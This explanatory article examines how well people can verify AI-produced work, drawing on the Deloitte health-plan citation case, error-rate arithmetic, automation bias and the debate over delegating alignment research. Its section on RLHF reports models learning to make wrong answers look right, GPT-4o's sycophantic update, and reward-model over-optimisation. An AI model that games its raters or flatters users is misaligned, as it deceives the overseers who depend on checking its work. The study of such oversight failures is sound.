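# Limits of human verification of AI-produced work

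## What it means to check AI-produced work

Verifying a piece of work means finding out whether it is correct rather than trusting whoever produced it. An AI system can write a report, a program or a mathematical proof in minutes, and its prose is fluent whether or not the content is right. The checker, who must decide whether to accept the result, often could not have produced it. What a checker can establish depends a good deal on the kind of claim, and a single page can contain several kinds.

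### One report, three kinds of check

In May 2025 the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador published a 526-page plan for staffing its health system, which the consulting firm Deloitte had written for nearly $1.6 million. At least four of its citations point to papers that do not exist or appear not to, according to *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I*, a news investigation published by The Independent that November. Deloitte replied that it had used AI "selectively", for a small number of citations, and had not used it to write the report (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). So this is a mild case, mostly human work with some AI output probably mixed in, but it is useful because a single passage contains a citation, a calculation and the basis for a recommendation.

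According to the passage, the financial incentives employers pay to attract and keep health workers save money in the medium and long term, because they cost less than recruiting and training replacements. The passage supports this claim by citing a paper on the cost-effectiveness of a retention programme for rural nurses.

The citation can be checked by looking it up. The Independent asked Martha MacLeod, one of the supposed co-authors, and she settled the matter by answering that her team had never done a cost-effectiveness analysis and had never had the financial data for one. Her answer is an external check, meaning something outside the work that can contradict it. Source documents, tests, measurements and proof-checking software can also serve as external checks. A checker has to find out both whether the source exists and whether it supports the sentence. Another of the plan's citations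 links to a real journal's website, but the linked article is about something else. The sentence it is cited for, that respiratory therapists in acute care reported more work and stress during the pandemic, is uncontroversial, so a checker should reject the citation but can still believe the sentence.

The claim about savings is, at least implicitly, a calculation, so checking it means redoing the calculation. Suppose (these figures are invented) that a hospital pays 100 nurses a bonus of $10,000 each, and that ten of them would otherwise have left. The hospital has spent $100,000 for each nurse the bonus retained, which saves money only if replacing a nurse costs more. Before anyone can do this calculation for the real plan, they need a specification, a statement of what the work should do or prove. "Medium and long term" is too vague because it doesn't give the number of years. The specification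 also needs to say whether bonuses to nurses who would have stayed anyway count as a cost. Once somebody has settled those points, two people with the same inputs should get the same answer. Here the inputs should have come from the paper that does not exist, so there was no calculation to redo.

Now suppose a minister reads the passage as advice to pay the bonuses. No database records whether that is good advice. It depends on how nurses will respond and on what else the money could buy. The outcome arrives only after the province has spent the money, and it is hard to separate from the effects of everything else that happened in the meantime. Deloitte said that it stood behind its recommendations and that correcting the citations would not affect the findings. That could be true, since a sound recommendation can have a bad footnote. But correcting the footnote doesn't show that the recommendation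 is sound, and a reader who had verified every other citation in the plan would still not know whether to pay the bonuses.

A task is crisp if there is an agreed test of success, as there is for the citation and, once someone has specified it, the calculation. The recommendation is fuzzy because people can score it only by using their judgement.

### Claim, artefact and verdict

Software can do some of this checking. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) separates three things that people tend to confuse. The claim is what an author asserts. The artefact is what somebody runs to check the claim, such as a script, a simulation or a theorem in a formal language. The verdict is what the tool reports, such as "proof accepted" or "p < 0.05". A well-tested tool makes the step from artefact to verdict dependable, but not the step from claim to artefact, in which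 somebody, now often an AI system, translates the author's words into something that runs.

Eigner and colleagues give a worked example from school calculus, the claim that the largest value of x·e^(−x) for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.36788, so the claim is false if 0.37 means exactly 37/100 but true if it means a number rounded to two decimal places. They had an AI agent check both readings with Lean, a proof assistant (software that mechanically checks every step of a formal proof), and with the algebra system Wolfram Language. Each tool refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one. All of these verdicts are correct, and only the person who wrote the claim can say which reading they meant.

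The calculation for the nurses' bonuses can go wrong in the same way. A spreadsheet might divide the million dollars by the 100 nurses who received a bonus, when it should divide by the ten who stayed because of it. The arithmetic is correct, but the result is $10,000 per nurse instead of $100,000. If a replacement costs $60,000, the spreadsheet shows a large saving where there is a loss. A correct verdict on the wrong artefact does not show whether the claim is true. In formal mathematics, this mismatch between artefact and claim is called misformalisation. Eigner and colleagues point out that running more tools does not fix this by itself, because tools that all work from the same misreading will agree with each other.

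One practical response comes from *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026), which proposes that AI research systems log each claim, its evidence and the result of any verification as separate records, so that a later contradiction can invalidate the claim without anyone rewriting the history. A reader in Newfoundland could have used such a log to check which conclusions relied on the four missing papers.

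A checker can also vouch for more than they checked. Someone who looks up five statements in a long report has checked only those five, but may be tempted to pass the whole report. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculated how much such a check shows when the checker picks statements at random and never errs on the ones picked. If a report has ten claims and two are false, five lookups miss both false claims 22% of the time. If the report is padded to 80 claims, with still only two false, five lookups miss both 88% of the time. For a checker who starts with even odds that the report is free of errors, a clean sample from the short version raises the probability to 82%. A clean sample from the long version raises it only to 53%.

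### How much wrong work gets through

Checkers make mistakes on the items they examine. To measure how often, a researcher needs ground truth, which is the correct answer established independently of the checker. Comparing the checker's decisions with ground truth gives two rates. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the checker rejects. The wrong outputs it accepts are false acceptances, so the false acceptance rate is one minus the catch rate. (Some studies call this the false positive rate, which is confusing if you think of the checker as looking for errors.) The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the checker rejects.

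Both rates describe the checker. Someone who has to use the accepted work usually wants to know something different, namely how much of it is wrong. For that they also need the error rate of the work as it comes in. Write e for the error rate, c for the catch rate and f for the false alarm rate. Then:

**wrong share of accepted work = e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]**

The fraction of accepted work that is wrong is the amount of wrong work the checker accepts divided by all the work the checker accepts, both wrong and correct.

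If 1,000 outputs have an error rate of 10%, and a checker has a catch rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 10%, the checker accepts 40 of the 100 wrong outputs and 810 of the 900 correct ones. Of the 850 accepted outputs, 4.7% are therefore wrong. An error rate of 10% is plausible, at least for citations. CISAC's *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* describes a draft national AI policy that South Africa withdrew after journalists found at least six fabricated citations among its 67.

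A better AI system might have an error rate of 2%, but the checker might also get worse at spotting the errors that remain.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Earlier system | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 10% | 2% |
| Catch rate | 60% | 30% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 40 | 14 |
| Correct outputs accepted | 810 | 882 |
| All outputs accepted | 850 | 896 |
| Wrong share of accepted work | 4.7% | 1.6% |

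The accepted work has improved by a factor of three, even though the checker catches half as large a share of the errors as before. The improvement comes from the AI system, so anyone who looked only at the quality of the accepted work would wrongly conclude that checking was going well. Without any checking, 2% of the work would have been wrong. With checking, 1.6% of the accepted work was wrong, and the checker rejected 98 correct outputs along with six wrong ones.

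It follows from the formula that checking makes the error rate of accepted work lower than that of incoming work only if c is greater than f, meaning the checker rejects a larger share of wrong work than of correct work. If the checker rejects both at the same rate, the error rate stays the same.

The figures in the table are illustrative, but experiments on visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in a scanned bag or a tumour in an X-ray, give some support to the assumption that the catch rate falls as errors become rarer. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* recounts a laboratory study in which searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) describe miss rates rising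 from about 10% to 30–40% across a wide range of such tasks, usually with fewer false alarms as well. Looking for a tumour is different from looking for a mistake in a legal brief, so this evidence is only suggestive. If the laboratory figures did carry over, a fall in the error rate from 10% to 1% would again greatly reduce accepted errors, from 16 per 1,000 outputs to three, even though the checker would catch a smaller share of them.

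The gain is not guaranteed, though. If the error rate in the first example had fallen only to 8% while the catch rate halved, 6.3% of accepted work would be wrong, up from 4.7%. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) derives a similar result in an economic model, where workers who overestimate an AI system reduce their effort so fast that a better system can lower joint output. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reports a similar effect in an experiment where an AI model checked drafts against company filings. When the model was told that the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they really did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft than when it was given the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts. With the true rate, it let none through. The experiment does not show whether people would react as sharply.

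The formula also shows why a single accuracy figure for a checker means little. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had AI models review 90 changes to a widely used web framework. The best performer, Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest tested effort, rejected 30 of the 55 wrong changes and two of the 35 correct ones. About 9% of the changes this reviewer accepts would be wrong if one incoming change in six were wrong, and about 32% if half were.

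The study also illustrates that a catch rate is only as reliable as the specification behind the labels. The labels "wrong" and "correct" came mainly from a strengthened set of tests, and the researchers changed 11 of the 90 after rechecking them. Even then, an AI model that examined the 55 changes labelled wrong judged that in 32 of them the written request did not require the behaviour that the failing test checked. If that is right, some of the reviewer's false acceptances were correct decisions.

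### Why AI safety depends on checking

Developers rely on human checkers while training a model, well before anyone uses it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict which output people will prefer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the language model then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, while staying close to a reference model. This process rewards approval, so if raters approve a wrong answer, training reinforces it. A model can therefore gain by making wrong answers look right, and experimenters have since seen this happen. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) warns that raters may also mark down a correct answer that they cannot follow. OpenAI ran into a related problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o. The update had added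 users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, according to the company's statement in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and that the company began withdrawing it after three days.

Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose work is too hard or too plentiful for unaided people to judge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) traces the concern with volume to Amodei and colleagues, who in 2016 framed the problem as making good use of limited human oversight, and the concern with difficulty to Bowman and colleagues, who in 2022 framed it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs.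 One proposal is debate, in which AI systems argue for and against a claim and a person judges the arguments instead of the underlying task. Another is to score the intermediate steps of a piece of reasoning, which suits mathematics because a step often has a checkable answer of its own. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that it is too early to rank these methods for AI agents doing open-ended work. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a frontier laboratory uses such a protocol in production, and they think the volume of AI output could overwhelm human reviewers long before its difficulty does.

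## When checking costs less than doing the work

Hopes for scalable oversight rest on the idea that a person can judge a piece of work with much less effort, and perhaps less skill, than it took to produce. Some problems clearly have this property. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of sudoku. A puzzle takes a long time to solve because the solver has to try many candidates, but anyone can check a completed grid by confirming that every row, column and box contains each digit once and that the printed clues are unchanged. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives a more extreme case. Recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second.

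### Problems that come with a certificate

Complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem needs, makes the idea precise with a class of problems called NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that an efficient procedure can check. For the question "can this sudoku be completed?", the certificate is a completed grid. In symbols, there is a checking procedure V and a polynomial p such that

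**x is a "yes" case exactly when V(x, w) accepts some certificate w of length at most p(|x|)**

where |x| is the length of x, and V's running time also grows no faster than a polynomial in |x|. The word "exactly" matters, because it means that no certificate can fool the procedure. If a sudoku has no solution, V rejects every grid. (The definition needs puzzles of every size, so theorists use grids larger than nine by nine.)

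Anyone with a checking procedure can also find solutions by proposing candidates and testing each one, as *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out. But there may be too many candidates to test, since a certificate of just 100 bits has about 10^30 possible values. The P versus NP question is whether there is always a way to avoid this kind of search, where P is the class of problems that an efficient procedure can solve outright. Most computer scientists believe the answer is no, but nobody has proved it.

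NP is a shaky basis for optimism about checking in general, because it contains, by definition, only problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check. Most work comes with no certificate, meaning extra information that makes the answer easy to verify. Deloitte, for example, could not have attached anything to its staffing plan that would let a minister confirm mechanically that the bonuses were a good idea. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) asks for a verifier that is accurate, takes few resources to run and is hard to exploit. It finds such verifiers only in formal domains, where proof-checking software, running a program or the rules of a game can settle whether an answer is right.

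Even in mathematics, a short proof may exist for only one of the two answers to a yes-or-no question. A completed grid proves that a sudoku has a solution, but for large grids in general, nobody knows of a comparably short proof that a sudoku has none. Similarly, one working attack refutes the claim that a program has no security holes, while confirming the claim means ruling out every possible attack.

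A producer can also leave out the certificate. Suppose someone multiplies two large primes, hands over only the product, and claims that it has exactly two prime factors. Multiplying them is quick, but as far as anyone knows, the checker would have to factor the number to confirm the claim. The checker's best response is to ask for the factors. Checkers of AI-produced work can sensibly do the same wherever something like the factors exists.

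If P and NP differ, no efficient procedure solves every instance of the hardest problems in NP. This claim concerns worst cases and how running time grows, so it implies very little about whether a tired reader will notice a second 7 in the third column of a Sudoku grid.

Where the only available check is a judgement of quality, a checker can still help by choosing among several outputs. *Rubric Curriculum RL* notes that this raises the expected quality without guaranteeing that the chosen output is correct. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* simulates a judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, and finds that picking the top-scoring output of 4,096 gives about half the improvement that a perfect judge would give. This result assumes that nobody has tuned the outputs to raise the judge's scores. The same paper cites a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues, who optimised against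 a fixed reward model and found that its scores kept rising while true quality peaked and then fell.

### Can someone who could not do the work recognise it?

The best-known argument from this asymmetry concerns alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, proposed that AI systems should do most of this research while people concentrate on evaluating it. He argued that evaluation is easier than generation in many domains. His examples included the complexity class NP, spectators who can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers who can compare smartphones they could never build. He added that employers have to judge their staff in far less time than the staff spend working, and that firms that couldn't do this at all would promote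 and fire people at random.

Leike's most concrete evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that had separate committees judge the same papers. By his estimate, writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet the committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Assuming each committee accepted a quarter of the papers, they would have agreed 62.5% of the time by choosing at random. The reviews therefore contain some real information, obtained with about 1% of the effort. But they are noisy, since on the same assumption the second committee would reject 46% of the papers that the first accepted. Agreement also doesn't show that the decisions were correct, because the committees could share a bias. Leike accordingly limited his claim to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

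John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, disagreed in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). Wentworth starts from a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some of them in green ink. The client doesn't understand the subject well enough to see that the request makes no sense, let alone to judge the result. Wentworth borrows a related point from the programmer and essayist Paul Graham, that a company with bad taste can't fix its products by hiring a great designer because it can't tell which designers are great. Wentworth thinks the worst part is that such clients don't realise they have failed, so they never start finding and fixing what went wrong.

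In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth applied this to ordinary shopping, arguing that in-depth research on any object in the house will usually show that it is bad in some way the buyer never noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Wentworth later gave the example of a desk and screen that hold the neck at an awkward angle. The neck hurts hours later, and connecting the pain to the furniture takes some investigation.

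Commenters on the post replied that a person can tell whether a water bottle is watertight, or whether a pepper grinder grinds pepper, without knowing how to make either.

Both sides are right about the water bottle, because some of its properties are easier to check than others. A buyer can fill it and see within a minute whether it leaks, but it takes a laboratory test to find out whether the plastic slowly releases something harmful. Leike had made much the same concession about nutritional supplements, where buyers can't measure the active ingredients and low-quality products often flood the market. Similarly, if a contractor delivers part of an app, the client can run it and see whether the buttons work, but a security hole doesn't show up in normal use. Leike added that a checker who suspects the code is malicious can't safely run it before reviewing it, and that rewriting it from scratch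 might then be easier than finding the hidden flaw.

Some of the disagreement is about what the principle means. One commenter objected that "easier than generation" doesn't mean "easy". By that standard, a hidden flaw in a refrigerator counts against the principle only if the buyer could more easily have built a better refrigerator, which is absurd. Wentworth answered that this comparison doesn't matter for a dangerous AI system. If there is even one property that people need to survive the system and cannot verify, they cannot safely delegate the work of aligning it. These positions are compatible, because delegation can work better than doing the work alone, as it does for refrigerators, and still not be reliable enough for a system that people get only one chance to build correctly.

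Leike also argued more generally that if nobody could recognise good alignment research, a human who solved the problem would be unable to convince anyone else, so human-only research would be in trouble too. A reviewer of Wentworth's 2023 post similarly argued that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. These arguments seem right for honest work by people trying to explain themselves, but they are weaker for work that training has shaped to win approval. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that such training removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they are least likely to catch. They add that some AI-generated solutions may rely on arguments that people cannot follow.

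By January 2026 Leike, now at Anthropic, was more optimistic overall, but *Alignment is not solved* (2026) reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite much of a year's work on them. Leike is hopeful because people should be able to read and understand what a human-level AI researcher does in their own field, and because many alignment problems now have a measurable score. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* proposes a middle position of first automating the research that experiments or formal methods can evaluate, then using the results to help with the rest. In August 2026, some Anthropic researchers similarly aimed automated research at alignment failures that already had public benchmarks, so that the score would not depend on fallible human judgement.

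### Bounded and unbounded checks

A clearer way to divide the examples comes from mathematics teaching. *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026) distinguishes bounded checks, which confirm an answer with little effort and without reconstructing it, from unbounded checks, which have no such shortcut.

A student who doesn't know how to find an eigenvector of a matrix, a vector that the matrix only scales, can still check a proposed one by multiplying. If A is the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) and v is the vector (1, 1), then Av is (3, 3), which is 3v, so v is an eigenvector of A. The student can likewise check a proposed solution to a differential equation by substituting it into the equation.

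Now suppose the AI system had to choose the equation. To model a population that starts at 10 animals, it could use exponential growth, which has no limit, or logistic growth, which levels off at, say, 1,000. When the exponential model has doubled once, the two models predict 20 and 19.8 animals. After ten doublings, they predict 10,240 and 912. Each formula satisfies its own equation, so both would pass a check by substitution. Early counts of the animals would hardly help the checker decide between them. The checker has to know something about food, territory and disease, which is what a person would need to know to choose the model.

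Osano concludes that without a bounded check, "verification collapses back into full competence", and that checking often requires more competence than doing the work, because a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid. The practical rule for students is to delegate only what they can independently verify.

Some of Osano's bounded checks can reveal errors but can't confirm that work is correct. A calculated probability of 1.3 is certainly wrong, but one of 0.4 could be wrong too. These checks are still useful because they often let a checker who lacks full competence reject bad work, even if that checker can't approve good work.

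The other qualification is that the skill needed to check work is separate from the time checking takes. NeurIPS reviewers are mostly researchers who could have written a similar paper, which is consistent with Osano's claim about competence. But they spend about 12 hours reviewing a paper that took 1,000 hours to produce. Leike's evidence is mainly about saving time, while Wentworth's objection is mainly about lacking skill, which is one reason both can sound convincing. An expert may save a lot of time by delegating work that a novice should not delegate at all.

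### The gap in language models

Researchers have also measured this asymmetry inside language models, where they call it the generation-verification gap. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it, and after further training on other material, they could recognise it for longer than they could produce it. But when the researchers changed a fact, the models gave the new answer and still accepted the old one as well.

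Mathematical proofs give a more mixed result. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, had mathematicians label 1,860 steps in solutions that three leading models of the time had written to olympiad-style problems. Each model then judged its own steps, and on most problems the share it judged correctly was higher than the share it had got right when writing. That is a low bar, because a model that approved every step would get the same score on both measures. In tests of a wider range of models, the weakest marked nearly every step correct. Models that were better at solving hard problems were generally better at checking, which suggests that checking may require some solving ability.

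AI models are sometimes better at producing answers than at checking them. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets. On ten of them, at least one of the models beat people at producing answers but did worse than people at picking the right answer from a list. On a summarisation task, GPT-4 picked correctly every time when the wrong options were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025) found cases in which models wrote down the correct answer to a Japanese riddle while reasoning, but gave a wrong one as their final answer. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) cites a study in which models were better at writing rules that decide whether a program's output is correct than at telling which of those rules were right.

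The size of the gap also depends on the checking method. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), a 14-billion-parameter model filtered its own answers to school mathematics problems. Its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points with one way of scoring the answers and rose by 3.2 with another. Practice at producing answers doesn't reliably improve checking either. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that models trained only to generate solutions improved little as verifiers, and that some got worse.

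These results do not establish how well humans check work. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, skill at producing answers was more closely linked to skill at recognising them in people than in GPT-4. A person who can write a good proof can therefore probably judge one too, but this is much less certain for a model. Most of the experiments also compare a model with itself, whereas a human checker usually judges the work of another system, perhaps one that knows the subject far better than the checker does. Finally, the experiments measure accuracy and do not measure how many hours a person would need for the same check.

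### Knowing when to stop

Checking a sudoku ends at the last box, but some checks have no definite end. Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech, is quoted on this problem by Wilkins (2026) in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors That It’s Erasing Any Productivity*. She says people generally know when something they are making is finished, or at least good enough. It is less obvious, she says, when to stop checking, because the checker doesn't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what form it might take.

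A check that finds no errors is some evidence that the work is correct. Suppose an AI system gets a job wrong 20% of the time, and an hour's check catches 60% of the wrong jobs and never raises a false alarm. If the check finds nothing, the chance that the work is wrong falls from 20% to about 9%. If a five-hour check catches 95%, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. More checking would lower it further but never to zero, so the natural point to stop is when another hour would cost more than it is likely to save.

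### What delegation costs

A simple formula makes the comparison possible. Let V be the hours spent checking, R the hours needed to redo a job that the checker rejects, and L the loss, also in hours, from each error that gets through. As before, e is the error rate and c is the catch rate. The expected cost of delegating one job is then:

**V + e·c·R + e(1 − c)·L**

The checker always does the check, redoes the work when the check finds an error, and suffers the loss when the check misses one. For simplicity, the formula ignores false alarms and assumes redone work is correct.

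As a made-up example, suppose an AI system gets a job wrong 20% of the time and redoing the job takes eight hours. A person could instead do the whole job in eight hours, with a 5% chance of an error.

| Expected cost in hours | Missed error costs 20 hours | Missed error costs 200 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate, no check | 4.0 | 40.0 |
| Delegate, 1-hour check (catches 60%) | 3.6 | 18.0 |
| Delegate, 5-hour check (catches 95%) | 6.7 | 8.5 |
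| Do the job oneself | 9.0 | 18.0 |

When a missed error wastes 20 hours, the quick check takes the least time overall. When a missed error wastes 200 hours, the thorough check takes far less time overall than any other option, and delegating with a quick check is no faster than doing the job oneself. The two checks take the same time overall when a missed error wastes about 65 hours. So the same checker, using the same AI system, should stop after an hour on an internal memo but keep going on a safety calculation.

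In the low-stakes case, the quick check saves less than half an hour over not checking, and even that assumes no false alarms. If the checker also rejected 10% of correct work and redid it, the total would rise from 3.6 to 4.2 hours, which is more than the total for accepting everything unread.

The formula also covers an unbounded check that takes as long as the work. If an eight-hour check catches 95% of errors, the total in the low-stakes case is 9.7 hours, so the person might as well do the job. In the high-stakes case the total is 11.5 hours, still less than the 18 if the person does the job. Delegation saves no labour in that case, but it helps because the AI system and the person both work through the job, which leaves errors in only 1% of finished jobs instead of 5%.

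All of this assumes that the checker knows c, which Wentworth's client does not. Suppose the client spends five hours checking each high-stakes job, believing that this catches 95% of the errors when it really catches 40%. The client expects a total of 8.5 hours per job, but the true figure is 29.6, far more than the 18 hours for a competent person doing the job unaided. The client may not find this out for a long time, because they missed the errors that would reveal the true catch rate.

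## Which errors people miss, and why

A check has four steps. The checker decides whether to check at all, chooses where to look, compares what is there with some evidence, and decides whether to accept the work. A wrong output gets through if any of these steps fails, so the catch rate is a product:

**c = P(checks) × P(looks in the right place) × P(notices the problem) × P(rejects)**

Each probability here assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose (with invented figures) that a checker examines 80% of outputs, looks at the faulty part in 70% of those, notices the problem 70% of the time and then rejects the work 90% of the time. The overall catch rate is only about 35%, even though none of the individual figures looks alarming. Most experiments pay people to check every item, so they leave out the first step and, in that respect, overstate the catch rate.

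### Deciding whether to check

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. Seventy per cent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they check at least sometimes, but only 13% said they always do. About a quarter mentioned comparing the output with other sources, often through a search engine. Some who don't check use AI only for things that don't matter, and some trust it after a run of good results. Others think checking defeats the purpose of using AI, and one wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." Respondents may want to sound careful, so the true rates of checking could well be lower.

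About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts something they know. This is a sensible use of limited time, but Kelley and colleagues point out that it fails when the user can't spot any of the errors in the output. Newfoundland's staffing plan cited a made-up paper on rural nurses that had a plausible topic and a real researcher's name on it. A reader who looked up only the odd-looking citations would probably have skipped it.

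Checking answers only when they seem suspicious also relies on people doubting the wrong ones. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German technical university three times over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Each survey included four maths problems, from finding 20% of 150 to maximising a profit under constraints. In the last survey, 93.8% of those asked about the hardest problem believed ChatGPT's solution was correct, but only 47.8% of the answers to it were right.

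The gap is large, but it is poorly measured. Only people who had used ChatGPT on the problem were supposed to answer the question about belief, so the two percentages probably describe different groups. The paper's abstract also gives the gap as 34.6 points, while these figures imply 46. The researchers asked people whether they could verify a solution but did not test whether they could. For difficult problems, the share saying yes rose from 86% to 91%, then fell to 68%. People may have lost some skill as they used AI more, or they may have become more realistic about their ability. The study still suggests that feeling sure of an AI system's answer is poor evidence that the answer is right.

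An organisation can make checks compulsory rather than leave the decision to individuals. For *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) built a tool for writing literature reviews that stops at three points until the user approves the AI system's draft. After about 15 minutes with it, 35% of 63 volunteers rated their trust in unchecked AI summaries at four or five out of five. Those who expected the tool to save them more time tended to give higher ratings. Neither a trust rating nor a click on the approve button shows how carefully someone checks.

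### Where people look, and when they stop

AI output can direct a checker's attention. Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, asked people to decide whether a cloudy image contained a perfect T among lopsided, L-like shapes. A mock AI system drew a blue box around any shape it had supposedly identified as a T. The researchers told participants that the system would sometimes be wrong.

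People noticed fairly easily when the system had boxed an L by mistake, because they only had to look inside the box. They were much worse at noticing a T it had left unmarked, because they had to search the whole image. Written work plausibly has the same asymmetry. A reader can look up every citation in a report, but nothing on the page shows which other studies it should have mentioned.

Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Going along with a system that is right 95% of the time is usually the correct decision, so the bias isn't simply laziness, and it does damage only in the other 5% of cases.

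Matzen and colleagues also varied how often the mock system was right, from 50% to 95% of images. Even a poor system helped people on the images it got right. But when the system was very accurate, people became less likely to notice its errors. This is good evidence for the first section's assumption that a checker's catch rate can fall as the AI system improves. Because the researchers simulated the system, they could make its errors rarer without making them subtler, which a real improvement might do. However, the task was only to search for letters, and the researchers told the online workers doing it to answer as quickly as possible.

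The visual-search experiments described earlier showed a similar pattern, which researchers call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that even trained radiologists and airport security officers are subject to it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe three possible mechanisms:

- People give up the search sooner.
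- They want stronger evidence before they call something a target.
- Their eyes are drawn less to features that a target would have.

Eye-tracking studies support at least the first. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people searching for rare targets look at fewer objects and are quicker to answer that nothing is there.

Telling people how common errors are doesn't seem to stop them from missing rare ones. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. Before each block, the experimenters told the students what share of the cells was cancerous. When that share was 10%, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average.

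Several obvious remedies have also failed to eliminate the effect. Becker and colleagues list experiments that made people wait before answering, filmed them, or showed them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. Planting known targets among the ordinary images and telling people afterwards where each target had been did help. In an experiment with 102 students, adding 50 such trials to 250 ordinary ones raised the catch rate on the ordinary ones, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. An earlier version did raise false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Many countries already require something similar at airports, where software projects fictitious weapons into the X-ray images of passengers' bags.

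A manager could do the same with AI-produced work by planting known errors in a reviewer's queue. But further experiments by Becker and colleagues suggest that the benefit comes from making targets seem more common and depends on the planted targets resembling the real ones. If that carries over to documents, planting fake citations would help reviewers catch fake citations but do little to help them catch a bad assumption in a cost model.

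### Comparing the answer with the evidence

A checker who has already read the AI system's answer doesn't start out neutral. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on how this bias might affect people who supervise AI systems.

In the chat experiment, 192 online workers each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose these subjects because most participants would know little about them. Participants guessed first, questioned GPT-3.5 freely, and then answered again. They knew that the model was usually right. The researchers had recorded the model's direct answers beforehand, and these were right for three of each participant's four questions.

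Accuracy rose from 55% before the chat to 71% after it. But participants would have scored 75% by copying the model's direct answer every time. The paper's figures make it possible to work out roughly what went wrong:

| | Participant ended with the right answer | Participant did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model's direct answer right (576 cases) | about 470 | about 100 |
| Model's direct answer wrong (192 cases) | 72 | 120 |

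Participants caught 38% of the wrong answers and rejected about 18% of the right ones (counting people who stayed undecided as rejecting the answer). They had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and about 20% of the answers they accepted were wrong, compared with 25% of all the model's answers. But because right answers were three times as common as wrong ones, participants rejected more right answers than wrong ones.

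Recchia and colleagues read through the 72 successes. In 20, the model produced arguments for the right answer during the chat, contradicting its earlier answer. In 40, the participant got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several lines of questioning, or did both. Looking for contradictions is therefore worth doing, although the researchers warn that it would probably fail against a model whose errors are consistent with one another.

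Before chatting, half of the participants also read arguments the model had written for both possible answers. This made no clear difference to their overall accuracy, but they did better when the model was wrong. That comparison was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

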